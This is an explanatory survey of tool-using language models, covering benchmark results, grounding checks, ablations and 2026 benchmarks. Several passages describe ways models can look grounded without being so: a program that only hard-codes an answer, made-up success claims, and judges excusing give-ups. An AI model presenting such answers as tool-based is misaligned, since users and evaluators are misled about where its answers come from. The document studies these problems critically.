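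Mistakes by the person or model that labels the claims carry over into these guarantees. The guarantees also hold only if new questions resemble the ones used to set the threshold. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) found the method fragile when the questions changed or the evidence included distracting material. An answer with every claim removed would also satisfy the guarantee, so the figure is of little use unless the reader knows how much of the answer is left.

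All these checks test whether a record supports the answer, so an answer from memory would pass if a matching record were attached. To guarantee that the answer also depends on the record, the model would have to write only the record's identifier and let the software fill in the number. The number would then always come from the tool, as it does in PAL, though the model would still have to choose the right record.

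## Benchmark scores and what they measure

A proof about tool use usually assumes a condition, such as that the program states the problem correctly. To find out how often a model meets the condition, researchers usually use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. The table gives the best-known scores from the five papers of 2022 and 2023.

| Method | Model | Test | Score | Compared with |
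|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRKL | J1-large, 7 billion parameters | Nine-digit additions, after training on one-digit ones | 100% | GPT-3 without a calculator: 9% on five-digit additions |
| ReAct | PaLM, 540 billion | HotpotQA, questions needing several facts | 27.4% | Chain of thought: 29.4% |
| ReAct | PaLM, 540 billion | FEVER, checking claims | 60.9% | Chain of thought: 56.3% |
| PAL | Codex | GSM8K, school maths | 72.0% | Chain of thought: 65.6% |
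| PAL | Codex | GSM-HARD, the same with large numbers | 61.2% | Chain of thought: 23.1% |
| Toolformer | GPT-J, 6.7 billion | T-REx, completing factual statements | 53.5% | GPT-3: 39.8% |
| Toolformer | GPT-J, 6.7 billion | ASDiv, school maths | 40.4% | GPT-3: 14.0% |
| Toolformer | GPT-J, 6.7 billion | TriviaQA, trivia questions | 48.8% | GPT-3: 65.9% |
| ToolLLM | ToolLLaMA, 7 billion | Requests to web services | 66.7% | ChatGPT: 64.8%; GPT-4: 71.1% |

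### Arithmetic

Tools helped most with arithmetic. After training only on one-digit problems, the MRKL model got every addition right, and at least 98% of multiplications at every length up to nine digits. Even without this training, it got every addition right when Karpas and colleagues put ten examples in the prompt, as long as the numbers were written in digits. GPT-3 had to work out its sums without a calculator, so its scores measure a different skill.

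The tests of wording were harder, and the model trained on digits scored just 15.6% on number words. In another test, Karpas and colleagues trained the model on about half of their 29 two-operation formulas and tested it on the rest, repeating this with ten different splits. Accuracy was above 90% for 22 of the formulas but only 29% for "Sum A and B and multiply by C".

Some results also varied widely from run to run. Models trained only on questions of the form "How much is x over y?" averaged 73% on the unfinished sentence "The ratio of x and y is". The standard deviation was 46 points across three to five runs, so training must have worked almost perfectly in some runs and largely failed in at least one.

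PAL's comparison with chain of thought is cleaner, because both used Codex. On GSM8K the gain was 6.4 percentage points. That is modest partly because half of the numbers in GSM8K are whole numbers from 0 to 8, which leaves little difficult arithmetic for Python to take over. For GSM-HARD, Gao and colleagues replaced one number in each question with a random whole number of up to seven digits. Chain of thought fell to 23.1% and PAL to 61.2%. (The text of the paper gives 20.1% and 61.5%, which doesn't change the picture.)

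Python adds large numbers as easily as small ones, so PAL's own 11-point drop must come from worse programs or from errors in the answer key. The key may slightly inflate PAL's score, since programs also produced most of the key's answers. If one of those programs was right only by coincidence, PAL could repeat its mistake and be marked correct.

PAL's lead on GSM8K also shrank when the model tried each problem 40 times and gave its most common answer. PAL scored 80.4% and chain of thought 78.0%. Slips in arithmetic probably differ from one attempt to the next, so a vote removes many of them without any tool, though it takes 40 times the computation. PAL's lead was wider on tasks that involve keeping track of many items, such as counting objects in a list, where it scored 96.7% and chain of thought 73.0%.

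Toolformer used the calculator on 97.9% of the maths problems and beat GPT-3, a model about 25 times its size, on all three problem sets: ASDiv, SVAMP and MAWPS. It scored 29.4% on SVAMP, compared with 10.0% for GPT-3, and 44.0% on MAWPS, compared with 19.8%. These are low scores for primary-school problems. Neither model had solved examples in its prompt, and Toolformer could make only one tool call per problem.

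### Questions about facts

Search helped less. On HotpotQA, ReAct scored slightly below chain of thought and below a prompt that asked only for the answer, which got 28.7%. On FEVER, ReAct scored 4.6 points higher than chain of thought. Yao and colleagues explain that a true and a false claim in FEVER may differ in only a small detail, so looking up the facts matters more.

The best results came from combining ReAct with a vote among sampled chains of thought. Starting with ReAct and falling back on the vote scored 35.1% on HotpotQA. Starting with the vote and falling back on ReAct scored 64.6% on FEVER. The vote alone, with 21 chains, scored 33.4% on HotpotQA and 60.4% on FEVER, so adding search raised the scores by 1.7 and 4.2 points. Systems trained specifically for these benchmarks scored 67.5% and 89.5% at the time.

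HotpotQA's scoring counted an answer as right only if it matched the reference exactly. Yao and colleagues read a sample of 50 wrong answers from each method and judged that 29% of ReAct's and 28% of chain of thought's were in fact right but worded differently from the reference. If those shares held for the whole test, each method would have answered just under half of the questions correctly, and the gap between them would hardly change.

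Prompting may also have understated how well ReAct can work. When smaller versions of PaLM were prompted, ReAct scored worst of the four methods tested. After the models were fine-tuned on 3,000 transcripts that ended in correct answers, ReAct scored best, and a fine-tuned model with 62 billion parameters beat every prompting method on the 540-billion-parameter model. The same paper's tests on games and shopping sites, where ReAct had larger leads, mainly measure what written thoughts contribute.

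Toolformer's results on factual tasks depended on which tool it could use. One task was to complete statements from three datasets, including T-REx. Schick and colleagues switched off Wikipedia search for this task because the statements came from Wikipedia. Toolformer sent a question to Atlas, a question-answering model, in 98.1% of cases and beat GPT-3 on all three datasets. Its scores therefore partly measure how accurately Atlas answers factual questions.

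For ordinary questions, Schick and colleagues switched off Atlas instead, because it had been trained on one of the test sets. Toolformer then had to rely on Wikipedia search, and it scored below GPT-3 on all three sets, by 2.7 points on WebQuestions, 4.9 on Natural Questions and 17.1 on TriviaQA. They blame the search engine, which often returned poor matches, and Toolformer's inability to reword a query and try again.

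Toolformer did slightly better than GPT-3 on questions whose answers change from year to year, such as which team a footballer plays for. Although these questions depend on the date, Toolformer used the calendar for only 0.2% of them, so the improvement came from other tools. On questions in six languages about English passages, translation calls helped, but Toolformer still did worse than the original GPT-J in German, Chinese and Arabic, apparently because fine-tuning on web pages had damaged its abilities in those languages.

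### How ChatGPT judged ToolLLaMA

The requests in ToolLLM have no answer key because live services return different data from day to day and many sequences of calls can satisfy the same request. Qin and colleagues therefore built ToolEval, which uses ChatGPT to judge whether a transcript passes. ChatGPT judges each transcript at least four times, and the majority verdict counts.

ToolLLaMA passed 66.7% of requests using depth-first search, slightly more than ChatGPT, whose solutions it had learned from, and less than GPT-4. Vicuna and Alpaca, two other models built on LLaMA and trained for conversation, passed none. In these tests each model was given the APIs that ChatGPT had used to write the request. When ToolLLaMA was instead given the five APIs its retriever proposed, its pass rate rose to 67.3%, which Qin and colleagues attribute to the retriever finding similar APIs that worked better.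 ToolLLaMA also coped with new tools, passing 62% of single-tool requests when the tools came from categories it had never seen, compared with 57% when they came from its training data.

ToolEval's main rules are these:

| What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The final answer completely resolves the request | Pass |
| The tools gave useful information, but the answer is incomplete or a refusal | Fail |
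| The model tried all the APIs, got nothing useful, and gave up or explained that it could not help | Pass |
| The model gave up after only a few calls | Fail |
| The request was impossible, and the model refused or gave up | Pass |
| The request was impossible, and the model claimed a success it had invented | Fail |

If the judge can't tell whether an answer resolves the request, the verdict is "unsure".

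Giving credit for a justified refusal is reasonable, and good for grounding, because otherwise a model would score better by making something up. But it means that a pass rate of 66.7% includes both completed requests and failures that the judge excused, so it isn't the share of users who got what they asked for. This makes some results hard to interpret. For example, ToolLLaMA, ChatGPT and GPT-4 all passed more of the requests that needed several tools from one category than of those that needed only one tool, although the first kind should be harder.

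Under the rules, the judge penalizes invention when the request is impossible. When the request is possible, the judge checks whether the answer resolves it, but doesn't have to trace each statement to something a tool returned. Suppose a user asks how many years apart the Brooklyn Bridge and the Golden Gate Bridge opened, and a landmarks service gives 1883 for the Brooklyn Bridge but has no entry for the Golden Gate Bridge. A model that recalls 1937 and answers 54 has resolved the request, and the judge could well pass it.

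ToolEval's second measure is the win rate, for which ChatGPT compares two transcripts and picks the better one. One of the six criteria is whether the answer accurately describes what the model did and what failed, which comes closer to measuring grounding. Another favours trying more APIs. Against ChatGPT using ReAct, ToolLLaMA won 60.0% of comparisons, ChatGPT with depth-first search won 64.3%, and GPT-4 won 70.4%. ToolLLaMA therefore trailed ChatGPT with depth-first search on win rate, although it led on the first measure.

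To check the judge, Qin and colleagues had people label transcripts from 300 requests for each of several systems. ChatGPT's judgments matched theirs on 87.1% of the pass verdicts and 80.3% of the comparisons. If ChatGPT and the people had each passed two thirds of the transcripts at random, they would have agreed about 56% of the time, so chance alone does not explain the agreement on pass verdicts. But ChatGPT still disagreed with people on about one pass verdict in eight, and ToolLLaMA's lead over ChatGPT was only 1.9 points. That lead could disappear if the judge was even slightly more lenient with one model than with the other. ChatGPT had also written the requests and the solutions that ToolLLaMA trained on, so it may have favoured answers in its own style. The human labels were an imperfect standard too, since even the experts often disagreed about which of two transcripts was better.

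ToolLLM's test is difficult to repeat. Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset*, point out that its services require access keys and limit how often they can be used. For their own benchmark, they collected 49,937 real APIs and tested them weekly while building it. Only 3,571, about 7%, were reliable and suitable enough to keep.

### Why the scores do not rank the methods

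The PAL and Toolformer papers share three sets of maths problems, but their scores are not directly comparable. PAL used Codex with eight solved problems in its prompt, while Toolformer used GPT-J with none. PAL scored 79.6% on ASDiv and 79.4% on SVAMP, and Toolformer scored 40.4% and 29.4%. Codex scored 76.9% on ASDiv with chain of thought and no tool, so most of the gap on that set comes from the model and prompt rather than the tools.

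The same problem affects a comparison within the PAL paper. Gao and colleagues report that PAL with Codex beat chain of thought with PaLM, a much larger model, by 15 points on GSM8K. Codex with chain of thought already beat PaLM by 8.7 points, so PAL accounts for the other 6.4.

The scoring rules differ as well. HotpotQA required the exact answer. For Toolformer, Schick and colleagues accepted a response to a trivia question if the correct answer appeared anywhere in the first 20 words, and for maths problems they usually took the first number the model wrote. ToolLLaMA's score is based on another language model's judgement. The tasks also hardly overlap. MRKL's score measures extracting numbers from a sentence, while ToolLLaMA's measures navigating thousands of unfamiliar services. Toolformer's 48.8% on TriviaQA and ReAct's 27.4% on HotpotQA therefore don't show which method is better at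 looking up facts.

A more useful comparison changes only the method and keeps the model, questions and scoring the same. PAL compares its method with chain of thought in this way on Codex, and ReAct does the same on PaLM.

### Could these scores detect an ungrounded answer?

In the MRKL tests, every answer came from the calculator, so there could be no ungrounded answers for the score to detect. PAL's answers always come from Python, but they can still be ungrounded. A model could solve the bakery problem itself and write a program containing only `answer = 74`, and the benchmark would mark it correct.

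ReAct was scored only on its final answers, so the San Marco answer counted as correct. When Yao and colleagues read transcripts, they found invented facts or reasoning behind 14% of the correct chain-of-thought answers, compared with 6% for ReAct. ReAct's correct answers were therefore better grounded, even though it scored lower on this benchmark. A correct answer on FEVER is even weaker evidence of grounding, because with only three possible verdicts a random guess is right about a third of the time.

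Toolformer's call rates show that the model called a tool, but not that it used the result. One of its tests gives better evidence of use. The test includes questions such as which day of the week it was 30 days ago, which no model can answer from training alone because the answer depends on the date of the test. GPT-3 got 0.8% right and Toolformer 27.3%. Schick and colleagues credit the calendar for the whole improvement, and no other source seems likely. Toolformer called the calendar on 54.8% of these questions, so it often failed to work out the answer even when it had the date.

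An ordinary accuracy score can give some evidence of grounding if the model can't answer the questions from memory or easily guess, because a correct answer then probably depends on a tool. Questions about today's date, a private client list or the product of two nine-digit numbers meet these conditions. Questions about when famous bridges opened don't, because the model may have memorised the answers. This approach becomes less reliable as models improve, because they memorise more facts and get better at arithmetic without tools.

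### Tool-calling benchmarks in 2026

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, or BFCL, mainly tests whether a model writes the right call. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* describes its basic method, which compares the function name and arguments in a call with accepted values. Software can do this for thousands of functions without running them. On the bridge question, it would catch a model that passed 1933 to the calculator instead of 1937. But because the functions don't run, this method can't check whether a model's answer rests on what they return.

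By 2025 the best models were doing well on single calls, but still had difficulty using memory, adapting to new information and planning over many steps. The weighting of the benchmark's fourth version reflects this. According to EvalScope, a software package for running evaluations, 40% of the overall score comes from agentic tasks, such as searching the web and storing information for later. Another 30% comes from conversations with several turns, some of which leave out a function or an argument the model needs. Single calls count for 20%. The remaining 10% is for "hallucination", which here means calling a function when none of the available ones is suitable.

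On LLM Stats' *BFCL-V4* leaderboard, which collects published results, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B has the top score, 72.9%. The leaderboard covers only eight models, so stronger ones may be missing.

Zhang and Zhu's benchmark, with 17,540 tasks in 29 languages, also focuses on the tool call. It scores whether a model chooses the right tools, gives the right arguments, follows the required format and writes its thoughts in the user's language. It does not score what the model tells the user after the tools have run.

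The τ-bench (tau-bench) family tests whole tasks. Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, launched it in June 2024. The model talks to a simulated customer, looks up records and makes changes such as rebooking a flight. The original version compares the company's database with the correct final state and checks that the model's messages contain certain required details. This is a good test of whether the agent completed the task, but a made-up claim in its messages would not necessarily lower the score.

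Scores on the original tasks are now high. In Sierra's comparison of voice and text agents, the best text models of the time, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, scored about 85% on a single attempt. Voice agents rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026. τ-Knowledge, a newer benchmark in the family, requires the agent to find the relevant rules in a large collection of company documents. It has proved much harder, though the best score rose from 25.5% in March 2026 to 37.4% in May.

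Benchmarks of this kind go out of date quickly. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced a banking test from the τ-bench family with a newer test of automating office work (*AI Model & API Providers Analysis*). It now classes the banking test and an earlier one on telecoms as legacy evaluations (*Intelligence Benchmarking*).

### Broad tests taken with tools

Developers also report scores on general tests that models may take with tools. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, has 2,500 very difficult questions from many academic subjects.

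Anthropic tested one of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, on this exam with and without tools. The model scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them, according to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a page that reproduces the details of the evaluation. The tools included web search and code execution, and the model could process up to three million tokens. Because the model could answer more than half of the questions by reasoning alone, a correct answer on the version with tools doesn't show that it needed them.

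Search creates a further problem because the exam's questions and answers are discussed online. Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss them. It also had another model, Claude Opus 4.6, check the transcripts for signs that the model had looked up an answer, and counted confirmed cases as wrong. An answer copied from a page discussing the exam would be correct and fully grounded in what the tool returned. Rejecting it makes sense because the exam is meant to test reasoning and knowledge. But the exam is far from measuring grounding, since the only answers that lose marks because of their source are grounded ones.

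The Remote Labor Index measures how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by mid-2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Part of the improvement probably came from better software around the models, so these scores are for whole systems.

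This is strong evidence of competence, of a kind that the benchmarks of 2022 couldn't provide, but it shows little about grounding. An animation or a product design may contain few factual claims to trace. A market report would contain many, and an invented figure would lower the score only if a reviewer noticed it.

### Benchmarks that score grounding separately

The best-known tests of tool use don't score grounding separately. Several report hallucination, but they define it differently. In BFCL it means calling an unsuitable function, and in APIBench it means naming an API that doesn't exist. Both measures cover only the call, not the final answer. When Qin and colleagues tested ToolLLaMA on APIBench, it hallucinated in 10.6% of cases on one part of the test, compared with 6.4% for Gorilla, a model trained specifically for that test, although ToolLLaMA was slightly more accurate.

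AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, does examine the answer. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives it 15% of the weight in the October version of its Intelligence Index, a composite of nine tests, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding hallucination. The hallucination part depends on how often a model gives a wrong answer, instead of declining to answer, on the questions it doesn't get right. The two parts can move in opposite directions. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1, the model gave wrong answers to 72.6% of these questions, up from 63.6% for Fable 5, but its overall score on the test stayed level because it made up for this elsewhere.

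Declining to guess is related to grounding, but a model can do it without using tools. The test gives full credit for a correct answer from memory, so a search agent that ignored its search results and recalled the opening years of both bridges would still get full marks.

Benchmarks that compare answers with evidence, such as those in *Orbit AI*, *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*, *ParaAgent* and *Beyond Correctness*, are mostly smaller and more specialised than those that don't. All four test whether the evidence supports the answer. Testing whether the answer depends on that evidence requires changing what the tool returns or removing the tool.

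## Experiments that remove one part of the method

PAL combines a model trained on code, eight solved examples, descriptive variable names and a Python interpreter to score 72.0% on GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths. An ablation removes one of these parts and keeps the rest. Removing the tool also helps test whether answers rest on what it returns, because a model that still gets a question right without the tool may not have needed its output.

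### PAL without Python

Gao and colleagues kept PAL's step-by-step programs but removed the interpreter, so the model had to write a program and then state what the program would return. Accuracy fell from 72.0% to 23.2%, little better than the 19.7% the model scored when it answered with no working.

They also tried the opposite, keeping the interpreter but shrinking each program to a single line such as `return 5 + 2 + 2`. This version scored 47.8%. Together the four results show how the steps and the interpreter combine:

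| | Without interpreter | With interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| No separate steps | 19.7% | 47.8% |
| Steps written as code | 23.2% | 72.0% |

Writing out the steps adds 24 points when Python runs them and less than four when it doesn't. The interpreter also helps much more when the model has broken the problem into steps.

However, the 49-point drop to 23.2% overstates what a model loses without Python. Chain of thought has no interpreter either, yet it scored 65.6%, so choosing PAL over it gains 6.4 points. A chain of thought records the result of each step, such as "93 + 39 = 132", and builds on it. Lines in PAL's programs, such as `total_received = mom_toys + dad_toys`, don't include results, so a model without an interpreter has to do all the sums at once at the end.

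Exact arithmetic may not account for all of those 6.4 points. Gao and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which an external calculator raised Codex's score on the same benchmark by only 2.3 points. The rest of PAL's advantage may come from writing the solution as a program, although the earlier experiments may have differed in other ways too.

PAL can also do worse than chain of thought. With text-davinci-001, an older OpenAI model that was poor at writing code, PAL solved 8.6% of the problems and chain of thought solved 26.5%. With its successor, text-davinci-002, PAL led by 65.8% to 46.9%. The interpreter was equally accurate in both cases, but the older model rarely wrote correct programs.

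### Names that only the model reads

To test whether variable names matter to the model, Gao and colleagues replaced descriptive names such as `money_left` in PAL's maths examples with single letters such as `e`. Python runs the code the same way with either kind of name, but accuracy fell from 71.8% to 59.0%, below the 63.1% that chain of thought scored in this comparison. When they kept the letters but added comments such as "price of each bagel", accuracy recovered to 69.0%.

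Variable names and comments don't affect what the interpreter computes, so the whole loss in accuracy must come from the model writing more wrong programs. On questions about coloured objects and dates, removing only the comments did little harm, but also replacing the variable names with random characters made PAL less accurate than chain of thought.

### Toolformer with its calls switched off

Toolformer is GPT-J trained further on web pages with tool calls inserted, so its advantage over GPT-J could come from the extra training, from the calls it makes in use, or from both. Two controls help to separate these effects. One is GPT-J trained further on web pages without calls, and the other is Toolformer with tool calls disabled.

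| Test | GPT-J | GPT-J, trained on pages without calls | Toolformer, calls off | Toolformer, calls on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASDiv, school maths | 7.5% | 9.6% | 14.8% | 40.4% |
| MAWPS, school maths | 9.9% | 9.3% | 15.0% | 44.0% |
| T-REx, completing statements | 31.9% | 33.2% | 34.9% | 53.5% |
| WebQuestions | 18.5% | 18.4% | 18.9% | 26.3% |
| TriviaQA | 43.9% | 45.6% | 46.7% | 48.8% |

On ASDiv, Toolformer without its tool calls still scored about twice as high as GPT-J. Training on the web pages alone explains only a small part of this improvement, so the many examples of sums with their results probably improved the model's own arithmetic. But using the calculator accounted for about 26 of the 33 points Toolformer gained. On TriviaQA, the search engine added just two points, so most of Toolformer's correct answers there must have come from memory.

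When four versions of GPT-2, with between 124 million and 1.6 billion parameters, were given the same training, those below about 775 million gained little from tools, except from Wikipedia search. Above that size, the gap between scores with and without tool calls stayed wide as the models grew, because larger models improved both at answering alone and at using tools.

### When Toolformer chooses to call

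In those tests, Toolformer started a call whenever the marker that opens one was among the ten most likely next tokens. Under ordinary decoding, where the marker has to be the most likely token, Toolformer called a tool for 40.3% of the T-REx statements. It completed the others without a tool and got 44.3% of them right, compared with 34.9% of the whole set when calls were switched off.

Those figures imply that, without tools, Toolformer would have got only about 21% right on the statements where it called a tool. With the calls, it got 53.0%. It therefore called tools mostly where it would otherwise have done badly. This fits its training, which kept only the calls that helped with words the model had found hard to predict.

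But it also missed many useful calls. Under the looser rule it called a tool for 98.1% of the statements, and its overall accuracy rose from 47.8% to 53.5%. On WebQuestions the share of questions with a call rose from 8.5% to 100%, and accuracy from 19.3% to 26.3%. However, Toolformer was no longer selective, and it scored only 22.5% on the few T-REx statements it still completed alone. Because the benchmarks don't penalise calls, they favour a model that always calls a tool over one that tries to judge when it should.

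### Searching compared with trying again

ToolLLM's depth-first search uses more calls than a single run of ReAct, so some of its benefit could come from the extra attempts. An experiment with ChatGPT controlled for this by repeating ReAct until it had used as many calls as the search, and counted a task as passed if any attempt succeeded.

| Requests that need | ReAct once | ReAct repeated at equal cost | Depth-first search |
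|---|---|---|---|
| One tool | 37.8% | 49.4% | 58.0% |
| Several tools from one category | 40.6% | 49.4% | 70.6% |
| Several tools from one collection | 27.6% | 34.6% | 62.8% |
| Average | 35.3% | 44.5% | 63.8% |

Extra attempts account for about a third of the improvement. The rest probably comes from keeping useful steps and showing the model what it has tried, whereas each new run of ReAct starts from nothing. The search's advantage was largest on requests that need several tools, where starting again discards more useful steps.

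ToolLLaMA, the model trained on this data, passed 66.7% of requests with the search and 29.0% without it. ChatGPT with the search also passed more requests (64.8%) than GPT-4 without it (57.2%). However, the scoring rules may overstate the benefit of the search. The judge is more likely to count giving up as a pass if the model has tried every API first, and a model that backs up and tries again will usually have tried more of them. Some of the additional passes could therefore be requests that the model still failed to complete.

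Replacing the retriever had an even larger effect on unfamiliar tools. On the HuggingFace part of APIBench, a benchmark from outside the project, ToolLLaMA wrote the right call in 16.8% of cases with its own retriever and in 88.8% when the testers supplied the correct API.

### ReAct without its thoughts

Yao and colleagues tested whether written thoughts help by deleting them from the examples in the prompt and keeping the tool calls and their results. This made little difference on factual questions. Without the thoughts, the model scored 25.7% on HotpotQA and 58.9% on FEVER, about two points below ReAct on each.

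The difference was much greater on tasks with many actions. ALFWorld is a text game in which the player does household jobs, such as finding a pan, cleaning it and putting it on a shelf. Yao and colleagues built six prompts for each kind of job and tested them on 134 games. With the best prompt, ReAct completed 71% of the games, compared with 45% for acting alone, without written thoughts. ReAct's average of 57% is a fairer guide to what a user could expect. Its relative advantage over acting alone averaged 62% across the six paired trials, which would put acting alone at roughly 35%. Without thoughts, the model often failed to split the job into parts or lost track of where things were.

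On WebShop, a simulated shop with more than a million real products, ReAct bought an item that met every requirement in 40.0% of cases, compared with 30.1% for acting without reasoning. Human experts succeeded in 59.6% of cases.

Yao and colleagues also tested narrower thoughts, modelled on those of Inner Monologue, an earlier system for robots. These thoughts cover only the current state of the environment and what remains to be done. With the best prompt of this kind, the model completed 53% of the ALFWorld games. It had trouble telling when it had finished one part of a job and guessing where an object was likely to be. ReAct's fuller thoughts address both problems. On cleaning jobs, though, the model did better with the narrower thoughts, completing 68% against 58% with ReAct's.

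### The challenge to ReAct

These results suggest that a model acts better because it reasons between actions. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) disputed that explanation in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*. They repeated the ALFWorld test with four newer models, keeping the games the same and changing the examples in the prompt one feature at a time.

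| Examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ReAct | 27.6% | 44.7% | 23.3% | 56.6% |
| All thoughts moved to the start | 46.6% | 61.9% | 43.3% | 50.0% |
| Thoughts replaced by a stock phrase | 30.0% | 41.0% | 36.6% | 30.0% |
| Failed actions added | 43.3% | 47.0% | 50.0% | 53.3% |
| Objects renamed with synonyms | 1.6% | 47.6% | 13.3% | 50.0% |
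| One example from a different kind of job | 28.3% | 17.9% | 16.6% | 60.0% |
| Both examples from a different kind of job | 1.6% | 5.2% | 0% | 6.6% |

Moving all the thoughts to the start helped the three OpenAI models, so they did not benefit from alternating thoughts with actions. The stock phrase, an instruction to take a deep breath and work step by step, had nothing to do with the game, yet it did little harm to those three models and seemed to help GPT-4. But when both examples came from another kind of task, every model nearly always failed. Verma and colleagues concluded that ReAct works because its examples closely resemble the task, and that the models copy from them instead of reasoning.

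*Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025) extended the work and added the comparison with acting alone. A later version of GPT-4 completed 70.0% of the games without thoughts and 26.7% with ReAct. GPT-3.5 Turbo also did better without thoughts, completing 34.3% compared with 27.6% with ReAct. The other two models did better with ReAct. GPT-3.5 Instruct completed 50.7% with it and 44.0% without thoughts, and Claude 3 Opus completed 56.6% and 43.3%.

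The GPT-4 result seriously weakens the claim that thoughts help in general, but the same data suggest that they help some models. Claude 3 Opus completed about 34 of 60 games with thoughts and 18 when the stock phrase replaced them, a drop too large to attribute to chance. For both GPT-3.5 models, a plan at the start beat acting alone by at least 12 points. That plan contains the same advice as ReAct's thoughts, so the problem for these models seems to have been the placement of the thoughts rather than their content.

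Some of the failures may also be due to formatting. The game accepts only commands in a fixed form, so a model that expresses a sensible plan in words the game rejects gets the same score as one with no plan. GPT-4o completed no games under any of the prompts because it kept adding explanations to its commands, and Bhambri and colleagues chose not to write software to strip them out. The command that followed a thought was invalid 40% of the time for GPT-3.5 Instruct and about 80% of the time for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

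This also affects the tests of similarity. In one, the models had to heat something, but both examples showed how to put an object somewhere, so neither included the command for heating. One relevant example was enough to restore the scores of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, as expected if they had been missing a command. But a missing command doesn't explain why GPT-3.5 Instruct's success rate fell from 52% to 9% when it had examples of placing one object and had to place two. Those examples contained every command it needed, so the charge of copying is convincing here.

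### How far the criticism reaches

The 2025 paper also covers WebShop, where no model completed more than 8% of the purchases with any prompt. For the two models tested on only 50 requests, the difference between 8% and 4% is two purchases. Scores this low can't show whether thoughts help. Bhambri and colleagues suggest that their randomly chosen requests resembled the example in the prompt less than the original study's requests did. That seems unlikely to explain a fall from 40%, since Yao and colleagues also tested 500 requests with a one-example prompt. Nobody can repeat the original experiment exactly, because it used PaLM, which Google has withdrawn.

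All the models in the two critical papers date from 2024 or earlier, and none was trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before acting. The papers are about prompting with handwritten examples, which later systems largely do without. OpenAI's o3 learned in training when to think and when to call a tool, so two badly chosen examples can't mislead it in the same way. That doesn't show whether its thoughts improve its actions. A better test is to train a model with and without a thinking step, as an experiment in the next section does.

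In *ReVision*, Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of extra thinking on Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large open model from Alibaba that already writes out its reasoning. The model answered questions about images and was given an optional scratchpad, a tool that only repeats the model's own note back to it. Accuracy rose by one point on an earth science test but fell on two tests of factual knowledge, from 65.6% to 61.5% and from 36.3% to 26.6%. Telling the model to think more, or forcing it to think after every three steps, also raised accuracy on the first test and lowered it on the other two.

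Their own method, ReVision, did better. It gives the model a tool that calls the same model separately, without search or code, to look at the image again in light of the search results. This raised accuracy on all six of their tests, by 1.3 to 7.5 points. But on the test with the 7.5-point gain, a dummy version that returned only a placeholder gained 5.5 points. Much of that improvement therefore came from having the option in the prompt rather than from the second look. This resembles the effect of the stock phrase on GPT-4.

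### The same questions with and without tools

Tools can raise average accuracy while making some answers worse, which only a question-by-question comparison can show. Pan and colleagues ran Qwen3.5 on the same 11,572 questions with and without a search engine, a page reader and Python. Accuracy rose from 57.8% to 60.1% with the tools, but the answers to 9.7% of the questions went from right to wrong.

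Since the average still rose, about 12% must have gone from wrong to right. Roughly a fifth of the results therefore changed, although the net gain was only 2.3 points. The extreme case is WorldVQA, a test of factual knowledge with 3,000 questions. With tools, the model missed more than 200 questions it had answered correctly without them and gained about as many others, so its accuracy rose only from 36.27% to 36.32%.

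The tools may not have caused all of these reversals, because models generate answers with some randomness and two runs without tools would also disagree on some questions. But one example shows how a tool can mislead. On a question about a map of old mines, the model without tools correctly linked an area marked for ironstone with longwall mining, a method of extracting a whole seam. With tools, it searched five times, learned that fireclay occurs alongside coal and that coal is commonly mined by longwall, and chose the wrong option. Both facts are reasonable, but they led the model away from the evidence on the map.

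Having tools also shortened the model's reasoning. Each stretch of reasoning was at least 60% shorter on all six tests, and the total reasoning per question fell on five of them. Pan and colleagues don't claim that the shorter reasoning caused the errors. A model that can run a calculation in Python has less to write out.

The paired runs are more informative about grounding than either average. For about 48% of the questions, the model was right both with tools and without them. Those questions make up four fifths of the ones it got right with tools, so it didn't need the tools for most of its correct answers. It may still have used what they returned, but the correctness of those answers is not evidence that it did.

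### A code tool that doesn't settle what to count

In Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DecoyCount*, the thing that stays fixed is the image and what changes is both the tool and the wording of the question. Their benchmark has 1,586 images, each with a feature that invites a particular wrong count. One shows six bottles in packaging printed with the number 24. Every image comes with a plain question and a version with a cue, such as an instruction to ignore written numbers, which never gives away the answer. They call the difference in accuracy the reasoning-alignment gap:

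gap = accuracy with the cue − accuracy without it

A large gap means the model can often count correctly once it knows what to count, but doesn't work out what to count from the plain question.

When three models were given a code interpreter, the gap between their accuracy with the cue and their accuracy on the plain questions widened. For GPT-6 Sol, one of OpenAI's recent models, accuracy rose from 27.3% to 35.7% on the plain questions and from 46.7% to 57.7% with the cue, so the gap widened from 19.3 points to 21.9. For Claude Opus 5.5, it widened from 12.0 points to 14.5. The third model, from Alibaba's Qwen family, had the largest increase in the gap, from 19.5 points to 26.6, but the software around that model changed as well.

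The gap grew by 2.6 points for GPT-6 Sol and 2.5 points for Claude, only a little more than the 1.93 points that Zhang and colleagues treat as noise. These increases also depend on how one measures the gap. The cue multiplied GPT-6 Sol's accuracy by 1.71 without the tool and by 1.61 with it, so in relative terms the gap narrowed slightly. Zhang and colleagues caution that the wider gap doesn't show that tools make a model worse at choosing what to count. The tool also led to longer reasoning, which may have helped more when the cue was present.

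The safer conclusion is that the interpreter made GPT-6 Sol more accurate but didn't remove its need for the cue. Python can analyse an image or add up a list, but the model has to decide whether a reflection of an apple counts as an apple before it writes the code, just as PAL's model had to decide whether to add or subtract the returned loaves.

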